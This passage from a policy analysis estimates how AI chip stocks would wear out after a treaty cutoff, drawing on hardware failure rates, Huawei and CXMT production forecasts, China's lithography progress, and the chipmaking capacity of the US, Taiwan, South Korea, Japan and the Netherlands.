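**Network links.** Large clusters use optical links, which convert electrical signals to light and back. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month at the Chinese company Alibaba. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips with one such link each would lose about 57 links a month. A state would need a steady supply of replacement optical modules, but these are small. Chinese companies make many of the world's optical modules, so China could probably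 replace its own, while another state might depend on Chinese sellers.

**Power and cooling.** Power supplies caused only three of Meta's 419 interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute two of 678 to cooling. These faults may be rare partly because operators keep backups and replace worn parts. When a pump does break, it can affect many servers at once. Replacement pumps and electrical equipment should be easier to find than AI chips because many industries use similar equipment, although custom liquid-cooling parts could cause delays.

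**Storage and firmware.** A bug in the firmware (built-in software) of Meta's solid-state drives locked some of them so they could no longer save data. Manufacturers normally supply the fix for such a bug. A withdrawing state could try to get the fix through a third country, since a file is far easier to smuggle than a server, or buy different drives.

**Drivers.** A driver is the software that lets a computer use its chips. Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in CUDA, the software most AI developers rely on, in August 2025, about eight years after those chips launched, according to Zeoli. Existing versions still work, so the end of support wouldn't stop a training run, but engineers would have to adapt new AI software to old drivers and fix security holes themselves.

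### Spares, salvage and slower running

A state that expects a cutoff can stockpile parts, but it shouldn't treat them all alike. An AI chip in a cupboard does no training, so it is usually better to put nearly all of them to work and let the total shrink. Power supplies, optical modules, drives and pumps are better things to store, because a missing cheap part can leave eight expensive chips idle. (Spare parts for chip factories are a separate problem, which affects how many new chips a state can make.)

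A big run does need a few complete servers on standby so that it can resume quickly. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra GPUs. Cui and colleagues estimate from simulations based on Delta's record that a large system would need 5 to 20% more capacity than the job itself uses. The spare servers can still run small experiments until they are needed.

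Engineers can also strip broken servers for parts. If 3% of the GPUs in 1,000 eight-GPU servers failed in a year, about 216 servers would have at least one dead GPU. By moving working GPUs between servers, engineers could get 970 complete servers and use the other 30 for parts. This is harder where several chips share one board, and engineers would have to test the salvaged chips. Faults also tend to cluster in a few servers. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Those would be natural ones to strip first.

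Heat shortens chip lives, so cooling is worth improving. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which covered over 100,000 GPU-years, found that reliability depended on how well heat escaped. Cold air entered at the bottom of each Titan cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026) found that GPUs near the top were less likely to survive.

Running chips more slowly also reduces heat, but it immediately reduces computing power. Suppose a 10% cut in speed halved yearly losses from 9% to 4.5%, which is probably generous. The slower chips would still need between four and five years to match the total training done by chips at full speed. If the state planned to train for only two or three years, it would get more training done by running its chips at full speed and accepting the extra losses.

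### Failures in very large runs

Even a fault that a restart fixes can waste a lot of time. Training chips work in sync, so when one fails, the others usually stop until engineers restart the run from its last saved copy, or checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours but still spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

Larger runs stop more often, and restarting them takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. That is almost three times as many failures per GPU as in their 32,000-GPU job, so a smaller cluster's low failure rate may not hold at larger scale. Each restart took up to ten minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful training. Meta then developed a method that divides the GPUs into groups and lets the others continue while one recovers. This raised useful training time to 80%.

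If a state could build a 100,000-chip cluster but not reproduce this method, it would get 45% less training from the same chips. At a failure rate of 9% a year, breakdowns would take more than six years to reduce training by as much. Meta has published the method, which would help the state, but getting it to work still takes skilled engineers and a big cluster to practise on. The state could also split its chips into smaller runs, but it would then have to train a less ambitious model.

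Some faults produce wrong answers without stopping the run. Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. A state that keeps old chips in service longer than usual would probably see more of these errors.

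### A frozen stock falls behind much faster than it wears out

In an open race, chip failures matter much less than rivals' purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 it expected similar growth that year. At that rate, a state that stopped adding chips would have about a third of its former share of the world total after a year, even if none of its chips failed.

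For China, which would start with about 10% of the world total, the decline would look like this:

| Years after the cutoff | No chips fail | 9% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If a treaty capped chip production and the other members only replaced chips that broke, their stock would stay level, and the withdrawing state's computing power would shrink relative to theirs by only 3 to 15% a year. To make the state fall behind as quickly as it would in an open race, the other members would have to lift the cap and start buying chips in large numbers again.

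## Estimating new production: China as the main case

A state with its own chip factories can replace some of the chips that fail after a cutoff, and perhaps add to its total. China is the best case study because its chipmakers have worked under foreign restrictions for years and several groups of analysts have estimated their output.

### Output follows the scarcest stage

An AI chip needs working logic dies, working stacks of HBM, and a factory that can package and test them. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so:

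finished chips = smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity) × share that pass final testing

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose a country has 3 million good dies, 4 million good stacks and enough packaging capacity for 2 million chips. The dies are enough for 1.5 million chips, but the stacks are enough for only 500,000. If 80% of those pass final testing, the country gets 400,000 chips. Another 800,000 stacks would add 80,000 chips, but another million dies would add none.

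The word "good" matters because many dies and stacks don't work. The share that do is called the yield. A factory prints many dies at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and defects land on it more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone processor work. With the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives 18% for the 910C's roughly 665 mm² dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so one wafer would supply about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

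This may explain why the 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the drop as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale. They may well be, but smaller dies are a sensible response, because at these yields a wafer of 950s provides more than twice the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs.

### What Huawei will make in 2026

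Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies make. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, worth about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips, worth about 23 million H100e. Epoch AI built the Huawei figure from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
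| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion rules. A 950 has about half an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed, which is about 76% of an H100's. The sum is within about 1% of Epoch AI's own total.

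The 910C row depends on how much foreign HBM is left. Chinese buyers had accumulated about 13 million stacks by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei had already made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. With 20% lost in packaging, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM met some of the demand in 2025, which left more of the stockpile unused.

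The smuggling estimate is speculative. It treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of restricted HBM at $15 per gigabyte. SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, because both companies' revenue had returned to normal.

Even past production is uncertain. Estimates for 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to SemiAnalysis's 805,000, with Epoch AI's at 800,000. An analyst should therefore allow for an error of at least a factor of two in the 2026 total, although the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts Huawei's output at only 6% of Nvidia's.

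### What a full cutoff would leave

Without the chips that use foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output falls from 1.5 million units to 990,000. Measured in computing power, it falls from about 870,000 H100e to 500,000, which is about 2% of Nvidia's output.

Most of the remaining chips are 950PRs, which are a poor fit for training. They can move only 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, half as much as the 910C. Huawei designed them for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data moved. A state could use 950PRs to serve users and switch better chips to training, but that helps only as long as it has better chips to switch. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output is about 120,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's.

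A stockpile postpones this drop. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its foreign HBM during 2026, so if China left a treaty in 2027, it would have none left unless it had built a new stockpile. It could build one quickly if suppliers cooperated. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between. At eight stacks per chip and 80% packaging yield, that is enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs.

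Huawei also had a large reserve of TSMC logic dies. It had obtained more than 2.9 million through a shell company, and SemiAnalysis expected them to run out by mid-2026. Replacing them is less of a problem because China's own logic factories have grown.

### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

"7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chips, and nothing on the chip has to measure seven nanometres. The finest lines on such a chip are still too close together for a DUV machine to print in one exposure, so the factory splits the pattern across several masks, which act as stencils for the light. It prints some of the lines, etches them into the wafer, coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between.

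TSMC used this method for its 7 nm chips in 2018, so it can work well when experts use it. But each extra exposure takes time on an expensive machine. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine can process only a quarter as many wafers for that layer. Each exposure must also line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, and a misalignment can ruin the die. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that the same approach caused Intel serious trouble with its 10 nm chips.

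SMIC has older equipment and less experience than TSMC. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm dies worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. According to American Affairs, SMIC is under pressure to push ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities, and its yields are low and inconsistent. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei's plan to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as powerful as the 950 therefore depends mainly on putting more silicon into each package.

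SMIC nevertheless has far more capacity than Huawei's AI chips need. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. At 25 chips per wafer, making a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month, less than 6% of that capacity. Most of the rest goes to phone processors and other companies' chips, which a government in a sprint could postpone.

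Logic dies could still become the scarcest part if SMIC's yields are much worse than 35%, or if its capacity is smaller than SemiAnalysis estimates. Epoch AI describes its projections as upper limits because logic or packaging could turn out to be scarcer than memory.

Huawei's announcements in September 2026 suggest a supply shortage. The Ascend 960DT, the training version, will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). This brings the 960DT forward by three quarters, but Huawei admits supply can't keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei also cut the planned size of its largest 960 system from 15,488 linked chips to 4,096, which experts cited in SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) blame on limits in both factory capacity and HBM. Launching earlier doesn't increase the HBM supply,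 and if the 960 uses twice as much HBM as the 950, the same supply will make half as many chips.

### Chinese memory

China's main hope for HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type that foreign companies have sold in volume since 2024. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays more detail from people who spoke to Reuters in October. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still expected to begin limited production by the end of the year because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. Huawei and three other designers had just raised their prices by 20 to 50%.

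If CXMT raised its yield to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as much usable memory from the same wafers, without building a new factory.

Epoch AI projects Chinese production from the number of wafers CXMT is likely to devote to HBM, which SemiAnalysis forecasts at 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller company, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028. That would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia would be growing too. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share would be about 3%.

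Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus all of XMC's. If other Chinese designers used the rest as efficiently as Huawei, China as a whole would make about 160,000 H100e from domestic HBM in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028.

China's production is small compared with Nvidia's, but it is probably enough to replace the chips that fail in China each year. China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own soil at the end of 2025. If 9% of those failed each year, it would lose about 160,000, roughly as many as it can already make with domestic HBM. At the more likely loss rate of 3%, its stock would grow. A cutoff of chips and memory therefore wouldn't by itself shrink China's computing power, provided its factories kept running.

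### How long would the factories keep running?

Epoch AI's projection assumes that CXMT expands on schedule. But CXMT relies heavily on foreign machines, and a full cutoff would end their delivery and servicing. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that an abrupt halt to ASML's deliveries or servicing would degrade CXMT's capacity, but doesn't estimate how quickly.

The MATCH Act, a proposed US law, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones, and would ban servicing of machines already in China. The Next Web reports that this would affect every advanced or nearly advanced chip factory there. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites Dutch reports that Washington was preparing to press for such a ban.

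**Servicing.** Outside repair firms might take over some servicing, but TrendForce doubts that they could fully replace the manufacturers on high-end equipment. *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* (Tom's Hardware) suggested that ASML's advanced DUV machines might become inoperable the year after a service ban. This is the only published time frame, and it is little more than a guess. Nobody has tested it, because the Dutch government was still allowing servicing in April 2026, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026).

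The best evidence comes from SMIC, which has expanded since American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in October 2022. But SMIC still had help from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so its experience probably understates the effect of a full service ban.

Chinese chipmakers have had plenty of time to stock up on spare parts. TrendForce reports that they bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading American and allied suppliers in a single year, and that about 70% of ASML's immersion DUV machines went to China in 2024. SemiAnalysis says CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools that year because it expected sanctions. It is unknown how many of these purchases were spare parts.

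Factories could also strip some machines for parts to repair others. A million Ascend chips need less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity, and HBM takes about a tenth of CXMT's wafers. A government willing to stop making other chips could therefore lose most of its lithography machines before AI chip production fell. The specialised tools that stack memory would be harder to keep running, because there are fewer idle ones to strip.

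**Photoresist** is the light-sensitive liquid that coats the wafer before each exposure. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of what the country's DUV machines need, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and most of the rest comes from Japan. A factory can't salvage photoresist from old machines, and the liquid usually keeps for months rather than years. Cutting other production would make the stock last longer, but only until it spoiled.

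Photoresist might be the first input to run out, although it would be easier to smuggle than servers. Each coat takes a few millilitres. If each wafer takes about 40 coats, CXMT would need roughly 4,000 litres a month for its 30,000 HBM wafers. But smugglers would have to find the exact grade each process uses and keep it cold and clean.

**Design software.** A factory can keep making a chip without the software used to design it, so losing American design software would mainly delay future chips. Huawei has needed licences for American supplies since 2019 and has still released several generations of Ascend chips, so the delay might be modest.

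Epoch AI considers chip packaging one of China's strengths. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and current export controls don't cover many packaging tools. A full cutoff would block new shipments of those tools, but the machines already installed would probably keep working after China's photoresist ran out.

An analyst might start from these figures:

| Input lost | Evidence | Guess at when AI chip output starts to fall |
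|---|---|---|
| Servicing | SMIC expanded without American engineers, but with others' help | 6 to 24 months |
| Spare parts | Large equipment purchases, but no count of parts | 1 to 3 years |
| Photoresist | Domestic share below 1%; size of stocks unknown | 3 to 12 months without smuggling |
| Design software | Huawei kept designing chips under restrictions | No effect on existing designs; 2 years or more for new ones |
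| Packaging tools | Experienced Chinese companies | More than 2 years |

The last column is guesswork. Improving it would require data from inside the factories, such as how often each machine stops and how many replacement parts are in stock.

To turn this into chips, suppose the cutoff comes at the end of 2026 and CXMT can't expand any further. Epoch AI's allowances for the gradual build-up of HBM production and the five-month delay reduce its 2026 figure to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would supply over a full year. If CXMT held that rate, China could make about 600,000 H100e a year with its own HBM. Over three years:

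| What happens to the factories | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output holds steady | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| Output holds for a year, then halves each year | 600,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 1.05 million |
| Output stops after six months | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |

Chips with lower-bandwidth memory could add as many as 380,000 H100e a year at the 2026 rate, mainly for running models. The middle row seems the most reasonable default for a full cutoff, since China could ration its machines and would have prepared. The top row fits a cutoff that covers chips and memory but not servicing or materials.

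The top row could also be too low. CXMT makes far more ordinary memory than HBM, and SemiAnalysis thinks China could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity. To convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, CXMT would need equipment that drills tiny holes through each memory die and fills them to form vertical connections. In 2025 it could still buy that equipment from Japan. If it has already stockpiled enough to convert a large share of its factories, its HBM output could keep growing after a cutoff.

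### Can China make its own lithography machines?

Chinese-made DUV machines would eventually make SMIC and CXMT less vulnerable. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was building immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. By comparison, China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024.

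DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and that factory tests were beginning at 28 nm, several generations behind what Huawei's AI chips need. In November, DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that SMEE, an older Chinese maker, claimed to buy in China over 90% of the key components for its chip-factory machines. If true, that is encouraging for China, but SMEE has mostly sold less advanced machines, and one missing component can stop production.

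The AI Futures Project forecasts when Chinese machines will support large-scale 7 nm production by comparing China's progress with ASML's. One method adds the 30 years between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 to the year SMEE was founded, 2002. This gives 2032, and using different milestones gives 2038. A second method is based on an estimate that China's 2025 prototype is about as good as an ASML machine from 2007. ASML and TSMC took another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm, which gives 2033 to 2036. The same methods put Chinese EUV production between 2037 and 2044.

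The forecast is based on ASML alone, and China may well be faster than ASML was. China knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take imported machines apart. It can also use AI systems that ASML didn't have. Aishengna's deliveries came after the forecast but shouldn't change it much, because the forecast already assumed that SMIC was testing a 28 nm prototype in 2025.

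China also has a prototype EUV machine that has yet to produce a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware. Even on the government's timetable, a sprint that began in 2027 would be well under way before the machine produced any working chips. Aishengna's machines might help sooner by printing the coarser layers of a chip, which would free ASML's machines for the finest ones.

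### Why some forecasts are more optimistic

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the market-research firm Futurum, predicts that American export controls will stop constraining Chinese AI by about 2028. Futurum expects SMIC to achieve production yields at 5 nm by the end of 2027, and CXMT to make HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, in 2028. Its evidence is mostly sales growth. CXMT's quarterly sales grew about 20-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, and Huawei's AI chip sales grew 14-fold in just over two years.

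Revenue is a weak guide to how much AI training a country can do. Most of CXMT's sales are ordinary memory, and shortages push up prices even when output doesn't grow. Huawei's growth in that period also depended on dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung, which a cutoff would stop. Futurum's prediction that CXMT would ship HBM3E equivalents in 2026 was roughly right about the date, but the yields in Popa's report suggest that high-volume production is still some way off.

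Futurum also sets a lower standard than Epoch AI. It asks when Chinese chips will be good enough to make sanctions ineffective, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia. Both could be right, because a country with 1% of Nvidia's output could still have enough chips to train dangerous AI, especially under a treaty that restricted everyone else.

The most important difference for a treaty is in Futurum's assumptions about supply. Futurum considers a multilateral cutoff of DUV machines and photoresist ingredients unlikely, but concedes that one could delay Chinese self-sufficiency beyond 2030. A treaty coalition would be attempting such a cutoff.

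Other high forecasts mostly assume more memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that China could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die, and about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The larger figure indicates how much China could produce if a memory supplier defected. Five million 910Cs would be equivalent to 3.8 million H100e. The smaller figure predates the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. The Council on Foreign Relations' deliberately generous high case has Huawei making 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

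In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. This would require several more years of buying and installing equipment, so the scenario applies if China stays in the treaty while it builds up its industry and then leaves.

### Training on Ascend chips

A chip that can run a finished model may still be hard to train on. Epoch AI found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in its database released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first reported to be trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5 in January 2024, followed a year later by a reasoning model, Spark X1. Neither was among the world's leading models.

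Huawei has also trained models on its own chips. In 2025, it reported training the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. As of July 2025, all of Huawei's publicly disclosed runs had used several thousand chips, while the largest Western clusters had hundreds of thousands. Meituan claims to have trained a model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were Ascends, the run would be a big increase in the scale of training on Ascends.

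DeepSeek had less success when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Developers complain that Huawei's software, CANN, crashes often, is poorly documented and works with few outside tools. Huawei has also sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code from Nvidia's software to CANN. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

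These problems should shrink with practice. The Ascend 950 supports a programming method closer to Nvidia's, and Huawei has released much of CANN for others to improve. A cutoff would also force China's best engineers to work on Ascend chips, since they could no longer expect more Nvidia chips. But the first large runs would probably have the most failures, at the time when failures would most hurt a state in a sprint.

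New Ascend chips should therefore count for less than their rated performance. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, roughly a fifth below its rated 76%. If the same reduction applied to newer chips, annual production of 600,000 H100e would be worth about 480,000, before any extra losses from linking the chips into a large cluster.

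## Comparing other chipmaking states with importers

In mid-2026 China had a little over 3 million H100e inside its borders, and its factories could probably add a few hundred thousand a year for a while after a cutoff. The United States has about seven times as many chips but can't yet finish a leading AI chip at home. Taiwan and South Korea could finish some, but have far fewer installed. Most importers could only run the chips they had already bought.

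### The United States: plenty of logic, no memory

The United States can already make the logic dies. TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, has produced 4 nm-class chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). By July 2026 it was making dies for the GB300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

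If the government took over this factory's schedule, it could get millions of AI chips a year. TSMC planned the factory for 20,000 wafers a month, which is also roughly the capacity of a newer 2 nm-class module, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of Blackwell's size. If two-thirds of them worked, each wafer would supply 20 two-die chips, and the factory would supply 4.8 million chips a year, or about 12 million H100e. That is half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Existing customers would lose supply, including Apple, which is getting more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026.

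TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025 but doesn't expect to make 3 nm chips there in volume, which Nvidia's Rubin generation needs, until the second half of 2027. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) puts the arrival of equipment at late 2026 for the second factory and September 2027 for the third. TSMC's current Arizona plans include six logic factories and two packaging plants, and it intends to build more. Once complete, the site should hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. A cutoff would probably stop most of this expansion, because the new factories need Dutch and Japanese machines.

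Intel makes its most advanced chips at Fab 52, also in Arizona. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts that line's maximum output at around 40,000 wafers a month, though this is an uncertain outside estimate. Intel could make AI dies there, but engineers would first have to redesign Nvidia's chips for Intel's process, which might take a year or more. In July 2025, Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla at a new plant in Taylor, Texas. As of late 2025, it planned to start production there in 2026.

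None of these plants makes HBM. The American company Micron makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. As of late 2025, it expected a new memory factory in Boise, Idaho, to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and a larger site in New York to start production around 2030. SK Hynix plans to start stacking HBM in Indiana in 2028, but with memory dies from South Korea.

Packaging is a little further along. Intel already joins dies in New Mexico, but it uses its own method, so a chip designed for TSMC's CoWoS would need changes first. TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and has not said when the plant will open. In June it also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand capacity in Arizona (Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC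 partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). Amkor's new Arizona plant is due to start production in early 2028.

At the end of 2026, the United States could finish almost none of the leading AI chips without sending anything abroad. Taiwan supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors as of January 2026, according to Chmura, an economics consultancy. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, a goal Taiwan calls impossible, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Even if the United States reached that goal, it would still need memory from abroad.

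If Micron's Idaho factory and Amkor's plant both open on time, the first complete American accelerators might appear in volume around 2028. Before then, the United States could probably build chips without HBM, as Huawei does with the 950PR, but these would be better for running models than for training them.

If the United States withdrew, it would have to rely on the chips it already had for the first year or two. It has 23 million H100e. Almost 20 million would still work after five years if 3% failed each year, and more than 14 million would if 9% failed each year.

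Whether anyone overtook the United States would depend mostly on the treaty. Suppose the world had 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States had 72% of them, or 36 million, leaving 14 million for everyone else. If the others kept adding 30 million a year, the pace that this total implies for 2026, they would catch up in about nine months. But they would struggle to keep that pace because they would lose American design software and chipmaking machines, including the EUV light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. At a third of the 2026 pace, catching up would take more than two years. If treaty members kept a tight cap on chip production, they might never catch up.

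### American dependence on Chinese materials

If China were in the coalition, the United States would lose Chinese supplies as well. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy originates in China. Even a small loss can matter, because a shortage of one cheap ingredient can stop an expensive factory. *No Gas, No Chips* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) makes this point about specialty gases and chemicals, a $5 billion industry on which the $1 trillion chip industry depends. It calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic but argues that strategic reserves and pre-approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage.

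A yttrium shortage would take time to hurt chipmakers, who use yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching machines and would notice the loss as those parts wore out. The United States gets 94% of its imported yttrium from China, according to IBISWorld, a market-research company. Buying from allies wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because South Korean chipmakers also got 47.5% of their rare-earth inputs from China in 2024. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this second-degree dependence and argues that it has received too little attention in American policy. China's mineral controls have not directly reduced chip output so far, according to *AI Supply Chains*, from the Japanese research institute RIETI.

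A shortage of circuit boards would hurt a country's economy more than its training sprint. China makes roughly half of the world's supply, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects in *Chained to China* (2025) that losing it would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. But a country that can't get new accelerators has little need for new boards to mount them on, beyond a few for repairs.

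### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

A state that controls one stage of chipmaking can stop other states from finishing chips, which gives it a strong bargaining position. But if it left the treaty, it would need every other stage too, because it can't train a model with only memory stacks or lithography machines.

A chipmaking state's position is stronger the sooner buyers feel the loss of its exports. If South Korea withheld its HBM, everyone else would have to share Micron's 18% of the market, and production of AI chips would fall steeply within a few months. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, existing factories would keep running and the shortage would develop over years. The supplier also needs to be the only seller. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that mismatched American, Japanese and Dutch rules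 let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American toolmakers couldn't supply.

Taiwan can make more of an AI chip than its reputation as a logic specialist suggests. It has TSMC's logic and packaging plants and, at Taichung, much of Micron's HBM production. TSMC also holds the masks for Nvidia's chips, so it could physically keep making them without Nvidia's permission. As a rough guess, if half of Micron's HBM came from Taichung and the factories kept running, Taiwan could finish about 9% of the world's 2026 AI chip output, or close to 3 million H100e a year. That is several times what China could make. Taiwan would still depend on Japanese photoresist and on foreign engineers to service its machines.

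South Korea has even more memory, but its other capabilities are weaker. Samsung makes advanced logic as well as HBM, and can package the two together. Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, designed its Rebel-Quad chip around Samsung's logic, memory and packaging, and rates it at about the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. South Korea could therefore probably make a complete AI chip today, although Rebellions designed this one mainly for running models rather than training them. It is unclear how many such chips Samsung could make, because its packaging lines for them are much smaller than TSMC's. South Korea should also start with a fair number of imported chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000, or about 650,000 H100e if all are Blackwells and all arrive.

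Japan makes chipmaking materials and machines and hosts some of Micron's HBM production, but it has no large factory for advanced logic. Rapidus, a government-backed company, aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027. TSMC's second Japanese factory could make 3 nm chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists its construction as stalled. Until one of these factories opens, Japan would have no advanced logic chips of its own to attach its HBM to.

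The Netherlands would get the least from its own industry. Besides ASML, it has ASM, which makes deposition machines, and Besi, which makes packaging machines, as KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* notes. None of the three makes chips, and ASML couldn't finish its own EUV machines for long without German optics and American light sources. In a sprint, the Netherlands would have to import chips, though with unusually good bargaining power.

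### Importers: who can log in to the chips?

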